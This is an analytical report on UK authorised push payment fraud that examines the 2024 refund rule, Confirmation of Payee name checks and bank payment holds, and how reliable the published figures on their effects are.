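The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose to 44,600 by June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Much of the increase came from small purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, and from scams that demand an upfront fee, such as for a fake job. Some firms also said that after they tightened checks on large payments, fraudsters told victims to send several smaller ones. Impersonation fraud, which made up 28% of the value of APP fraud in April 2023, is among the types that fell most clearly, though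 the figures for individual scam types lack the six-month adjustment and are only a guide.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule took effect across the whole market on one day, so there was no comparable group of unaffected UK firms. Other countries' fraud and payment systems differ too much from the UK's to provide a comparison. Frontier instead checked whether the firms with the most to lose improved the most, as they should have if the rule worked.

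After the rule, the firms with the worst fraud records improved more than those with the best. Before it, the firms with the worst record on incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the firms with the best. The five worst then cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut. For outgoing fraud, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

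Interviews with the firms also fit the changes in liability. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code expected its liability to rise to "15, 20 million" pounds a year. Its chief executive led a review that produced new detection models, a system for holding suspicious payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half the forecast. A large signatory said it had already planned its improvements on outgoing payments, but that the 50:50 split had strengthened the case for spending on mule detection.

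Some of the pattern would probably have appeared anyway. A firm's fraud rate over nine months reflects both lasting weaknesses and bad luck, such as one gang finding a gap in its checks. Some of the five firms with the worst rates will have had an unusually bad year and will improve when their luck changes. Some of the best will get worse, which fits the 64% rise at one of them. But changes in luck move fraud between firms and leave the market total roughly the same, whereas the total fell. A gap of 25 to 40 times is also too wide to be mostly luck.

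A stronger rival explanation is that firms with poor controls were catching up, since they can make large improvements cheaply. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises them, was already examining how they dealt with mule accounts and APP fraud. Other measures introduced at about the same time would also have helped weak firms most. Payee name checks spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, and a law of 30 October 2024 gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments.

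Banks that already refunded most victims had been improving before the rule. One large firm spent £3.6 million on extra and more senior fraud staff, which, along with better software, helped raise the share of attempted scam money it detected from about 37% in 2021 to 53% in 2025. In 2024, another signatory introduced new rules for spotting suspect payments and a notice in its app showing whether the bank was really on the phone to the customer. It reported a fall of more than 70% in scams by people posing as its staff. Such a notice might have exposed Helen's caller within seconds, and the bank had reason to build it with or without a new rule.

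Comparing losses with 2023 could also understate what banks achieved, because it assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed level. Cheaper AI tools and growing online payments may well have pushed it up. If scam attempts across the market grew as fast as BioCatch recorded at nine institutions in 2025 while losses fell, banks must have been stopping a larger share of them. Nobody has measured how much fraud there would have been without the rule.

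The refund rule probably caused a good part of the 21% fall, but how much is unknown. The evidence is strongest for incoming payments, where no other change gave so many firms such a direct financial reason to act.

### Why the banks' own total went up

UK Finance reports that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million, which seems to contradict all this. The main reason for the conflict is that UK Finance counts a loss in the year the bank closed the claim. Investment scams take about 18 months on average to come to light, according to Refundee, a claims company that examined 594 of its own cases. A saver who paid into a fake fund in the summer of 2024, before the rule, and discovered the fraud in late 2025 therefore adds to the 2025 total.

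Frontier's comparison would leave out that saver, who took more than six months to report the fraud. Its 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about investment scams, which made up 38% of all APP losses in 2025. It is better evidence about frauds like Helen's, which victims usually discover quickly.

All of the growth came from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays the person they meant to pay, and that person is a criminal. Losses from these scams rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Losses from frauds that divert money from a genuine payee, which include impersonation and fake invoices, fell to £139 million. That was just under a quarter of the total, down from over half in 2020. Liability gives banks a motive to stop both kinds, but their tools work less well on a customer who has checked the payee's name and is sure of the investment. One firm described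 prevention of small, one-off scam payments as "almost non-existent".

Late reporting "alone does not account for the rapid rise", according to UK Finance. As a check, Frontier dated its own data by claim and found claims 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, excluding investment scams, rose 21% over the same two years. The match supports Frontier's view that the two datasets are consistent, but it also means that claims for scams that usually surface sooner were higher a year after the rule than before it. Romance scams can also take a long time to surface, and Frontier had to assume that the last three months of 2025 matched the three before. Even so, the figures suggest that losses fell around the time the rule began and were rising again by the middle of 2025, which a twelve-month average would hide.

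More recent refund data also show little sign that the first year's fall, though real, has continued. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began and 23% above the average of the previous three quarters. There were fewer eligible claims than in the third quarter of 2025, so the average refund had grown. Some of the growth arose because scams that took place after the rule began but were slow to come to light were still entering the figures during 2025. None of it comes from scams before the rule, because the data exclude payments made before 7 October 2024.

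### Where the fraud moved

Losses on two routes that the rule does not cover rose sharply, on Frontier's estimates for personal customers.

| Route outside the rule | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Claims, 2023 | Claims, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to foreign accounts | £21m | £60m | 3,200 | 11,900 |
| Payments to crypto exchanges | about £59m | about £153m | 22,000 | 52,000 |

The international figures look more like displacement. International losses were steady from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled as UK firms tightened their checks on incoming money. The £39 million increase is about half the size of the £73 million fall in domestic fraud. It is an upper limit on the fraud the rule pushed abroad, since some of the growth might have happened anyway. The stronger checks on outgoing payments may also have stopped some international scams.

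The rise in crypto losses is harder to attribute to the rule. Losses were already growing in the spring of 2023, before the regulator had settled its policy. They grew fastest while firms were preparing for the rule and have fallen slightly since it took effect, although the number of claims has kept rising. Wider use of crypto probably accounts for part of the growth. Many firms also include these payments in their ordinary APP figures, so most of the increase is already in the 21% calculation, and adding it would count it twice. The estimate is rough because Frontier scaled it up from 13 firms with a little over half of Faster Payments volume.

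Scams between two accounts at the same firm also rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, though the sums grew much less. Fraud using stolen cards or logins stayed about level, at £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025, so there is no sign that criminals switched back from persuading victims to breaking into accounts.

Most of the people Frontier interviewed believed that fraud had at least partly moved elsewhere. Frontier also cites Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller (2025), who studied 1.19 million posts on cybercrime forums and found more discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology after firms introduced it. This shows that criminals adapted, but not how much money they recovered by doing so.

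### Did the rule save more than it cost?

Frontier scaled up 17 firms' answers to estimate that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on detection, claims handling, disputes and reporting. It compared this cost with the fall in fraud, leaving out refunds because they only change who bears the loss. The industry's total refund bill hardly changed, since firms refunded a larger share of smaller losses.

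| Step in the calculation | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|
| £73m less fraud, minus £44m–£56m in costs | £17m to £29m |
| Add £18m in case scams reported late fell by as much | £35m to £47m |
| Subtract £39m in case the rule caused all the growth in international scams | −£4m to £8m |

Frontier still thinks the rule was probably worth its cost, because fraud would have grown without it. The conclusion depends on that assumption, since the estimated range includes zero. The 2023 baseline was about £350 million a year, so if fraud would otherwise have grown by 10%, the benefit is £35 million larger and the rule is clearly worthwhile. Growth of just over 1% would raise the bottom of the range to zero. But if catching up and other new measures produced a quarter of the fall, the benefit shrinks by about £23 million and the whole range is negative. The costs might then shrink too, because firms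 would have made some of the same investments without the rule.

The sum leaves out the cost of extra friction and delay to honest customers, which the regulator estimated before the rule began at between £6 million and £25 million a year. Frontier found more friction, mainly on payments that looked risky, but did not estimate its cost. Including the regulator's estimate would move the range to between −£29 million and £2 million.

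This calculation also leaves out distress. Frontier estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year, and in a survey for the regulator 85% of victims described long-term effects. To cancel a £29 million shortfall, each avoided scam would have to spare its victim harm worth about £830 beyond the money lost. That figure seems low for someone in Helen's position but is too high for someone who lost £50 on concert tickets, and most scams are more like the ticket case. In money alone, the rule roughly broke even in its first year.

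Consumers were about £73 million a year better off, which happens to equal the fall in fraud. Of this, £39 million came from more generous refunds and £34 million from avoiding losses they would previously have borne themselves. Firms paid for the new controls. One firm's refund bill fell by £14 million a year, while another's rose by £18 million. For most firms, any increase in refunds was under 0.5% of revenue, but at one it reached 2.6%.

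### Why refund rates run from 61% to 97%

Official and industry sources quote four different refund rates, mostly because they divide by different totals.

| Rate | Source | Losses counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | UK Finance | All APP losses from personal accounts, including payments abroad | 2024 |
| 65% | Frontier | All confirmed scams over Faster Payments, including many that the rule excludes | January to September 2025 |
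| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator | Only claims that firms judged eligible | October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 97% | Payment Systems Regulator | Claims "in-scope of the policy" | Announced with the 2026 evaluation |

A gap like the one between the regulator's 88% and Frontier's 65% could arise simply because one rate covers eligible losses and the other covers all losses. If a bank's customers lose £100 to scams, £20 of which they sent to crypto exchanges, and the bank rejects another £5 for other reasons, it accepts £75 as eligible. A refund of £66 is then 88% of eligible losses and 66% of all losses. The rate on eligible claims is below 100% because firms can deduct the excess and need not refund anything above the cap.

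The 61% mostly describes the period before the rule, so comparing it with the 88% greatly overstates the improvement. On Frontier's consistent measure, the rate rose from 54% to 65%. UK Finance's own rate for personal accounts was 64% in 2025, which supports the 65%. The 97% is the least useful of the four figures because the regulator gave no method for it.

The 65% figure is the best guide for a victim who doesn't yet know whether the bank will accept the claim. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the rule's first 18 months, and firms judged 301,500 of them (69%) eligible. Some of the rest were civil disputes (disagreements with a genuine seller), which are hard to distinguish from fraud. Five firms rejected 20% of claims by value as civil disputes, while others rejected 2% or less.

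How much victims get back therefore still depends partly on their bank. Frontier found that firms that had signed the old code refunded 73% of losses on average, while firms that had not signed refunded 35%, up from 16%. Individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because some have many more customers who pay crypto exchanges and partly because firms keep records differently. The regulator says it will consult by the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

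### Do refunds make people careless?

Critics of the refund rule predicted that customers would have less reason to check before sending money, and that some might invent a scam to claim a refund. The usual answer is that firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the claim was false.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they count how often firms refused claims, and several firms told Frontier that gross negligence is so hard to establish that they had stopped trying. Most of the larger firms used the exception in fewer than 1% of cases or not at all, while one firm that had not signed the old code rejected 28% of claims by value. When firms refused claims, the most common reason was that the customer had not answered questions about the claim, which does not show how careful the customer was when paying. There are no figures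 from before the rule to compare these with.

Better evidence on whether the rule made customers careless comes from how many knew about it. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and about half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. People who had never heard of the rule cannot have become careless because of it, though some may have had a general sense that banks refund fraud. The share of claims from customers who had claimed before did rise, but the rise started before the rule and did not speed up afterwards.

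The objection that refunds make customers careless is more plausible for small purchases than for impersonation. One firm complained that customers no longer bother to check before buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. The number of purchase-scam payments has risen by more than 10% since the rule began, but criminals switching to smaller payments would produce the same rise. Helen, by contrast, thought she was rescuing her savings. The prospect of a refund could have made her careless only if she had suspected fraud and decided the risk was worth taking.

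False claims may be increasing, though from a low level. Among 18 firms, suspected cases rose from about 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 after it, and their value rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. Medium and large firms that had not signed the old code accounted for all of the increase. Firms also say they sometimes pay claims they doubt because they can't prove their suspicions in time, so the confirmed 0.5% is probably an underestimate. Consumer groups reply that a firm with real doubts can pause the deadline and investigate.

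Low awareness of refunds may not last. In the same survey, 53% of people who had received a refund were confident they would get their money back if they were defrauded, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims.

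## Does checking the payee's name stop impersonation fraud?

A bank that wants to avoid paying refunds needs a way to tell fraudulent payments from honest ones. One simple method is to check whether the name the payer typed matches the name on the account, which is called Confirmation of Payee in the UK and Verification of Payee in the EU. This check has clearly reduced payments sent to the wrong account by mistake. Its effect on fraud is smaller and much harder to measure, partly because criminals have found ways round it.

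### How the check works

When Helen adds a new payee, she types a name, a sort code and an account number. Her bank sends these details to the firm that holds the account, which compares the name with its own records and replies before any money moves. Finastra's *Streamlining Financial Transactions* (2025), a guide from a payments software company, lists the four possible results:

- **Match:** the name and the type of account are both right.
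- **Close match:** the name is nearly right, and Helen sees the one on the account so that she can correct it.
- **No match:** the account is in a different name, which Helen does not see.
- **Unavailable:** the reply took too long, the account holder opted out or the account does not exist.

Helen can normally go ahead with the payment even if the names don't match. The EU check works in much the same way. The ECB lists the possible results as match, close match, no match and "other". Banks must offer the check free for both ordinary and instant transfers.

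The check has two built-in limits. UK banks run it only when a customer sets up a new payee or changes an existing payee's account details, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021). The receiving firm also compares the account only with the name the customer typed, and does not know who the customer thinks they are paying.

### Three versions of Helen's call

Suppose the caller tells Helen to move her £8,000 into the bank's "holding account". She types the bank's name, but the account belongs to the student, so the check returns "no match". The caller has no explanation ready. Helen wonders why her bank can't receive money in its own name, so she hangs up and dials the number on her card.

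The check is even better suited to email fraud, because the criminal isn't there to explain away a mismatch. If a house buyer gets "new bank details" in an email that appears to come from their solicitor, and the solicitor's name doesn't match the account, the obvious next step is to phone the solicitor. The American couple who wired $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers fell for this kind of fraud.

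In the version from the start of this report, the caller says he has opened a safe account for Helen. She types her own name and again sees no match, but this time he has told her to expect the warning, claiming that the account is too new to show up. Banks told the Payment Systems Regulator that fraudsters often used this excuse. Predicting the warning may even make the caller seem more trustworthy when it appears. Once Helen has accepted the payee, she can send more money without seeing the warning again, and victims of such calls often pay more than once.

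A better-prepared criminal avoids the warning. He controls an account in the name of a small company that sounds like a bank's customer protection department, and he tells Helen to type that name. The receiving firm correctly reports a match. The regulator found evidence that fraudsters steered victims to mule accounts with matching names, then used the match to convince them that the payment was genuine.

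Getting such an account takes more effort than recruiting a student, since the criminal has to set up a company and pass a bank's checks on it. But he may not need one, because he could give Helen the student's real name and say it belongs to the officer handling her case. She would type the name and see a match. The check therefore protects a victim who already has a particular payee in mind better than one who gets both the name and the reason for it from the criminal.

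### From six banking groups to almost every UK firm

The Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest UK banking groups to introduce the check in 2019, and most of their accounts had it by July 2020. These groups handled about 90% of transactions over Faster Payments and CHAPS, the UK's system for large same-day transfers. More than 40 other firms then joined voluntarily. In October 2022 the regulator ordered the remaining firms to introduce it too, some by 31 October 2023 and the rest by 31 October 2024.

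The Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) counted about 250 firms that had to meet the later deadline. About 180 met it, and by October 2025 only four firms still lacked the check. More than 320 organisations now offer it, including over 99% of those that initiate Faster Payments, and they complete over two million checks a day. The order was due to expire on 1 November 2026, but in July the regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) proposed removing that date because new firms might otherwise choose not to offer the check.

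New Zealand introduced its own version of the check in 2024 and Australia in July 2025, according to Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, an article by a member of the Pay.UK team that built the British service. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025, and those in the rest of the EU have until 9 July 2027. There is little evidence from the EU's first year. ABBL's *Verification of Payee* (2026), published by Luxembourg's banking association four months after the launch, lists limiting impersonation fraud as one of the check's benefits but does not measure the effect.

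### Where the 17% figure comes from

Companies that sell payee checks often credit them with a 17% fall in UK APP fraud. The number probably comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), where it means something much narrower.

The regulator looked at the four types of fraud that a name check might catch: impersonation of police or bank staff, impersonation of other organisations, fake invoices and CEO scams. These made up about half of all APP losses in 2021. The regulator then compared receiving firms that offered the check with those that did not, using frauds that customers of the six largest groups had fallen for.

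| Change from the third quarter of 2020 to | By value | By number |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | no discernible effect | no discernible effect |

The 17% is therefore the largest of the estimates by value, and it applies to only half of APP fraud. Six months later, the regulator found no effect. Criminals may have learned to explain the warnings away by then. The comparison had also become less reliable, because firms kept joining the service and those still outside it were increasingly unusual.

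Even the early figures may exaggerate the benefit, because the method counts fraud that moves to firms without the check as a reduction in fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms with the check receive £80 million of stolen money a year and firms without it receive £20 million. If criminals then move £8 million from the first group to the second, fraud falls by 10% at firms with the check and rises by 40% at the others. The check looks very effective, but victims have still lost £100 million.

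There are signs that scams moved to firms without the check. In the last quarter of 2020, scams sent to firms with the check fell while those sent to firms without it rose. By then, customers of the six big groups were making more of these scam payments to firms without the check than to accounts within the six groups, even though those groups are far larger. By 2022, firms without the check received less than 5% of the value of Faster Payments but 15% to 20% of the value of the relevant scams.

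Some of that imbalance may be older than the check, since mules may always have preferred smaller firms for reasons such as easier sign-up. Several of the big banks did not keep detailed records of where scam payments went before mid-2020, so the earlier pattern is unclear. But the banks overwhelmingly told the regulator that fraud was shifting.

The regulator concluded that almost every firm needed the check. It estimated that extending it to the remaining firms, then thought to number about 400, would prevent between £6.5 million and £19 million of fraud a year and cost about £20 million. The estimate assumed a 10% to 17% reduction in fraud and left out the most recent result, which showed no effect. The regulator still judged the extension worthwhile, mainly because closing the gaps would leave criminals with fewer firms to turn to, and because it would spare victims distress and prevent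 about £2 million of mistaken payments. Closing the gaps was a sound aim, but criminals could still use accounts with matching names or accounts abroad, which the UK service cannot check.

### What has happened since

Pay.UK's figures for the whole period since the launch look better. Claims for money sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of Faster Payments transactions, and losses to "some types of fraud" have fallen by 20% to 40%. The Payment Systems Regulator cited both figures in July 2026 as evidence that the check works.

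The 59% figure for wrong-account claims is convincing, even though it only compares claims before and after the check. Claims began to fall as the first banks introduced it, and people who mistype account details aren't trying to get around it.

The evidence for the fraud figure is weaker. According to Finextra, the figure comes from UK Finance's annual loss data. Between 2020 and 2024, losses to people impersonating police officers and bank staff fell by 25%, and losses to people impersonating other organisations fell by 33%, which fits the quoted range. But combined losses rose by 46% in 2021, the first full year in which the largest banks had the check. Losses fell later, while banks were also adding other controls and, from October 2024, were subject to the new refund rule. The check may have contributed to the fall, but the annual totals cannot show by how much.

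Some evidence suggests that name checks reduce fraud. The Lending Standards Board, which oversaw the voluntary refund code, found that name-check warnings accounted for a quarter of the payments that customers abandoned at four banks. The regulator's response paper, also called *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), reports a continuing fall in the number and value of scams that went ahead after a "no match" warning. More customers may have been heeding the warning, but the fall could also have come from criminals switching to accounts that matched or could not be checked.

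Since 2020, APP losses have shifted from diverted payments towards purchase and investment scams. An effective name check would produce this shift, because the payee's name usually matches in those scams. Better bank monitoring and more fraudulent advertising could also explain much of it.

### The Dutch 81%

The figure for the Netherlands is more striking but harder to trace. FinTech Global's *EU instant payment rules* (2026) reports a claim by Tietoevry Banking, which sells payee verification, that the check helped to cut "all-cause fraud" there by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. The article gives no dates, starting level or definition of fraud. In 2022, an unnamed supplier told the UK regulator about a European country, quite possibly the Netherlands, where fraud and misdirected payments had both fallen by more than three-quarters. The regulator cautioned that the UK might see smaller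 falls.

Dutch figures from before name checks suggest that the 81% reduction is more modest than it sounds. When Rabobank launched the country's first name check in September 2017, customers were reporting about 1,300 incorrect transfers a month to Dutch banks, and more than 200 cases a month in which they suspected fraud, according to Finextra's *Rabobank introduces IBAN-Name Check* (2017). If the 81% refers to cases like these, it represents around 160 fewer a month, which is useful but is not an 81% cut in all Dutch payment fraud.

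Rabobank's own figures also need care. The Dutch publisher Nextens reports the bank's statement that transfers to wrong accounts had halved and that the check was preventing about 1,500 mistakes a day. Customers of all Dutch banks together had been reporting fewer than that in a month, so Rabobank must have been counting mistakes that customers corrected when they saw the warning, or would never have reported.

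The check did not end fraud in the Netherlands. The supplier SurePay says it provides the check to practically every Dutch bank (Holland FinTech, 2023), yet the Dutch central bank's *Banks and payment institutions take action against payment fraud* (DNB, 2026) describes payment fraud as rising. This does not disprove the 81%, because fraud could be rising from a lower level than before. Firms also told DNB that synthetic identities, meaning invented customers, are becoming more common, which would let criminals open accounts in whatever name the victim expects to see.

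### Why the 2026 evaluation could not settle the question

Frontier Economics' evaluation of the UK refund rule offers little help because it did not cover Confirmation of Payee. Even if it had, the check's effect would have been almost impossible to find, because the six largest banking groups had already had the check for about three years when the evaluation's 2023 baseline period began. The baseline fraud figure therefore already reflected any reduction the check had produced at those banks.

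Twenty-nine of the smaller firms had to introduce the name check by 31 October 2023, in the middle of the baseline period, and the last group's deadline was 24 days after the refund rule began. Some of the improvement at firms with the worst fraud records may therefore be due to the name check rather than the refund rule, and the evaluation cannot separate their effects.

A better test would track how much stolen money arrived at each small firm before and after it joined. Around 65 firms missed the 2024 deadline, and about 20 still had no check in January 2025. For a few months these late firms were subject to the refund rule but had no name check, which makes them a natural comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect, since a firm that misses a regulator's deadline may have weak fraud controls in general, but it would be more informative than national totals.

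### Honest mismatches and ignored warnings

Names fail to match for many innocent reasons. PayTechLaw's *Verification of Payee (VoP) under the Instant Payment Regulation (EU)* lists nicknames, abbreviations, trading names and outdated bank records. A mismatch can also occur when a supplier sells its unpaid invoices to a finance company, because the customer then pays an account whose name differs from the one on the invoice. For company accounts, EU rules let banks match on a trading name or tax number instead of the legal name, which should remove some of these mismatches.

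By a rough calculation, most "no match" warnings are false alarms. UK customers make around 35,000 scam payments a month, and two million name checks a day is about 60 million a month. If every scam payment had followed a check, about one checked payment in 1,700 would be fraudulent. The regulator's 2026 consultation repeats a claim by Form3, a payments technology company, that a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent when the name does not match. Even if that claim is right, only about one in 70 payments that trigger a warning would be fraudulent.

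Firms and consumer groups told the Payment Systems Regulator in 2021 that customers could not always tell "no match" from "partial match" or "unavailable", and that some had "click fatigue". Wording also varied between banks. Some respondents wanted standard messages, while others suggested delaying a payment after a "no match" to give the customer and the bank time to think. A delay would be more useful against Helen's caller than a clearer message, because he can explain away a message on the spot.

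False alarms also harm the people waiting to be paid. Suppliers of the check told the Payment Systems Regulator that banks had warned new customers of building societies and pension funds that their new accounts could not be checked, and that many of these customers never paid in any money. Universal coverage should have removed most of these warnings. Firms bear the remaining cost, which the regulator estimated at £30,000 to £100,000 a year for a small firm. In the EU, some companies fear that checks will delay large batches of payments, such as a monthly payroll. Tietoevry disputes this, saying the check takes place before the payment begins.

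### Sending more than a name

The sending and receiving firms could use the check to exchange more than a name before the money leaves. If the student's firm could tell Helen's bank that his account was three weeks old and had never received more than £200, the bank would have reason to stop the payment even if the name matched.

Rabobank has added a "Fraud Risk Indicator" to its name check to help it detect criminals and reduce false alarms, according to Finextra's *Rabobank and SurePay introduce Fraud Risk Indicator*. In *UK payments fraud regime working well, watchdog says as it plans refinements* (Seers, 2025), the Payment Systems Regulator's policy chief raised the possibility of including transaction data in the UK's name checks. Pay.UK is exploring tools that would use further data to identify suspect accounts before a payment goes through. Such a signal would go to the bank and not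 to Helen, so her caller could not explain it away.

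## Do delays, limits and blocked payments reduce losses?

If Helen's bank learns that the account she is paying is three weeks old, it still has to decide whether to warn her, call her, hold the payment or refuse it. These measures also affect legitimate payments, which outnumber fraudulent ones by thousands to one. Singapore publishes detailed figures on its interventions, and losses there have fallen, though holding payments is only one of several likely causes. The UK has given banks longer to hold suspicious payments but has little data on how they use the time.

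### How a bank scores a payment

Software at Helen's bank estimates how likely her payment is to be fraudulent by combining several kinds of evidence. Each has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Helen's payment | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | She has never paid this account | A new builder or landlord |
| Amount | £8,000, nearly her whole balance | Moving savings to a better rate |
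| Behaviour | She is on a long phone call while paying | Chatting to a relative |
| Receiving account | Three weeks old, with little money paid in before | Someone who has just changed banks |

A combination of warning signs is much rarer than any one sign. Many customers pay a new builder, but few transfer their whole balance to a three-week-old account while on the phone. One large UK bank told Frontier Economics that it combines the results of 33 AI models to pick out payments for staff to discuss with customers. Of the 23 firms that described their controls, 20 had expanded their own monitoring since April 2023. Some also buy data on the risk of the receiving account, or on how the customer is using their device, which can suggest that someone is giving them instructions.

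The score then determines the response. Most payments go through untouched, a doubtful one triggers a warning or a question, and a more suspicious one leads to a phone call, a hold or a refusal. Many firms that used to show warnings for any payment above a fixed sum now choose warnings according to risk. About 15 firms had changed their warnings, around 12 had increased their direct contact with customers, and eight had introduced holds.

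### Why rare fraud makes friction expensive

In the first year of the refund rule, scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments. Suppose a bank's filter catches half of that and wrongly stops only 0.1% of genuine money. Out of each £1 million, it stops £58 of fraud and about £1,000 of genuine payments, which is roughly £17 of genuine money for each £1 of fraud. In general:

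**genuine money stopped per £1 of fraud stopped ≈ share of genuine money stopped ÷ (share of fraud caught × share of all money that is fraudulent)**

| Share of fraud caught | Share of genuine money stopped | Genuine money stopped per £1 of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | £172 |
| 50% | 0.1% | £17 |
| 80% | 0.1% | £11 |
| 50% | 0.01% | £1.70 |

Raising the share of fraud caught from 50% to 80% cuts the ratio by about a third, while making 90% fewer mistakes cuts it by 90%.

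The ratio makes friction look worse than it is, because the bank usually delays a genuine payment and then sends it. The filter prevents £58 of loss for every £1,000 of genuine payments it stops, so it is worth having if stopping them causes less than £58 of harm. Answering a phone call about a £1,000 rent payment is far less trouble than that, but a company that cannot pay its staff on time may suffer much more. Some of the £58 may still be lost if the victim finds another way to pay.

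Fraud is rarer still among business payments. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) covers UK open banking payments, which customers start from an app or website other than their bank's. In the first quarter of 2026, 0.024% of consumers' payments were fraudulent, against 0.003% of businesses' payments. If a filter had the same error rates for both groups, it would stop about eight times as many genuine payments for each fraud it caught among businesses as among consumers.

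### Choosing which payments to stop

A bank can improve the ratio by concentrating on the payments where fraud is most common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the money goes to recently opened accounts that the customer has never paid before, and that this 2% contains 60% of the fraud. Out of each £1 million, £20,000 goes to these accounts, and about £70 of that is fraudulent, which is 30 times the average rate. The bank can therefore be much stricter with these payments. If it stops 80% of the fraud among them and 1% of the genuine money, it catches about £56 of fraud and delays about £200 of genuine payments. That is almost as much fraud as the general filter caught, with a fifth of the disruption.

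To do this, the sending firm needs outside information about which accounts are risky. In a Singapore trial, the police gave selected banks the numbers of accounts linked to scams and details of their holders. For every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In a UK pilot, open banking companies told banks what each payment was for and whether they had a contract with the merchant. Delesalle and Davey say the data would help banks find fraud and reduce false alarms, though they work for the organisation that developed the scheme.

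Warnings are more useful when they address the likely type of scam. A general message about fraud gives Helen no reason to doubt her caller, but a warning about callers who claim that an account is unsafe describes her situation. That warning would not help someone buying trainers from a stranger, who needs to hear that the trainers may not exist. Firms told Frontier that they test different warnings for different scams and payment sizes.

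Some banks told Delesalle and Davey that more targeted checks were beginning to reduce fraud in open banking payments. But across all the firms that supplied data, the fraudulent share of these payments doubled, from 0.012% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.024% a year later. Fraud through a particular open banking company sometimes rose at one bank and then appeared to shift to another. This pattern could be due to late reporting, or to criminals leaving a bank that had tightened its checks.

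### The UK's longer hold

Until 30 October 2024, UK banks had to send or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day, according to Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*. Banks can now take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. If a customer orders a payment on a Friday afternoon, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish those grounds and can then hold the money until the end of Thursday.

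The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets limits on this power in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The bank needs facts to support its suspicion, and an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. It may use the delay only to contact the customer, the police or another firm involved, and it must release the money as soon as its suspicion is resolved. It must tell Helen about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day. The power covers only sterling payments within the UK, so it does not apply to transfers abroad, where losses are growing fast.

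There are no good figures on how much fraud the longer hold has stopped. The FCA (2024) planned to judge it partly by how many delayed payments firms went on to complete. Frontier's evaluation did not cover the longer hold, and firms gave Frontier no comparable data on how often they held payments or how many of those payments were genuine. One firm said it held more payments after the refund rule began, but later resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones.

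Six of the 12 firms that had not signed the old voluntary refund code had introduced or changed delays, compared with two of the 11 signatories. The longer hold began only 23 days after the refund rule, so its effect on fraud at the non-signatories is hard to separate from the effect of their new liability.

### When the victim lies to the bank

A hold helps only if Helen changes her mind or the bank learns enough to refuse the payment. Suppose her caller has told her that bank staff are involved in the theft, so she must not mention him, and that if anyone asks, she should say the money is for a new kitchen. When the bank rings, she passes its security questions and repeats the kitchen story.

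PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) describes an American lawsuit over a $390,000 scam. The suit alleges that employees of the bank PNC missed warning signs during two transactions on consecutive days. Victims may come to the branch in person, as the article points out, so staff have to notice when somebody else is directing the customer.

Asking Helen whether she is sure is therefore useless. It is better to ask for evidence that she would have only if her cover story were true. One firm told Frontier that it distinguishes between raising an alert and asking the customer for evidence. If the bank asks to see the kitchen company's quote, Helen has nothing to show. Staff can then explain how safe-account scams work and why her payment resembles one. The FCA expects the notice of a delay to give customers enough information to understand the risk. The delay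 itself also helps, because the caller has to keep her convinced overnight, when she may talk to a friend.

Another problem is that the bank's own call sounds like the criminal's. Helen has now heard from two people who say they work in the fraud team, and the first has warned her about the second. An in-app notice like the one a UK bank introduced in 2024 would help her tell them apart, and major banks in Singapore have begun to send one when they call a customer. These notices are almost no burden to honest customers and don't delay payments.

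Criminals can also disguise the payment. Banks told Delesalle and Davey that fraudsters had coached some victims into opening a new account in the victim's own name and sending money there. The name check returns a match, and the transfer looks like someone moving their savings.

A customer whose bank refuses a payment can try again from an account elsewhere. Firms raised this with the FCA, whose guidance confirms that a bank may try to dissuade the customer from paying by another route. Under a Singapore law in force since 1 July 2025, police can order banks to restrict the accounts of someone who refuses to believe the evidence of a scam, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). They had issued two such orders by 20 August.

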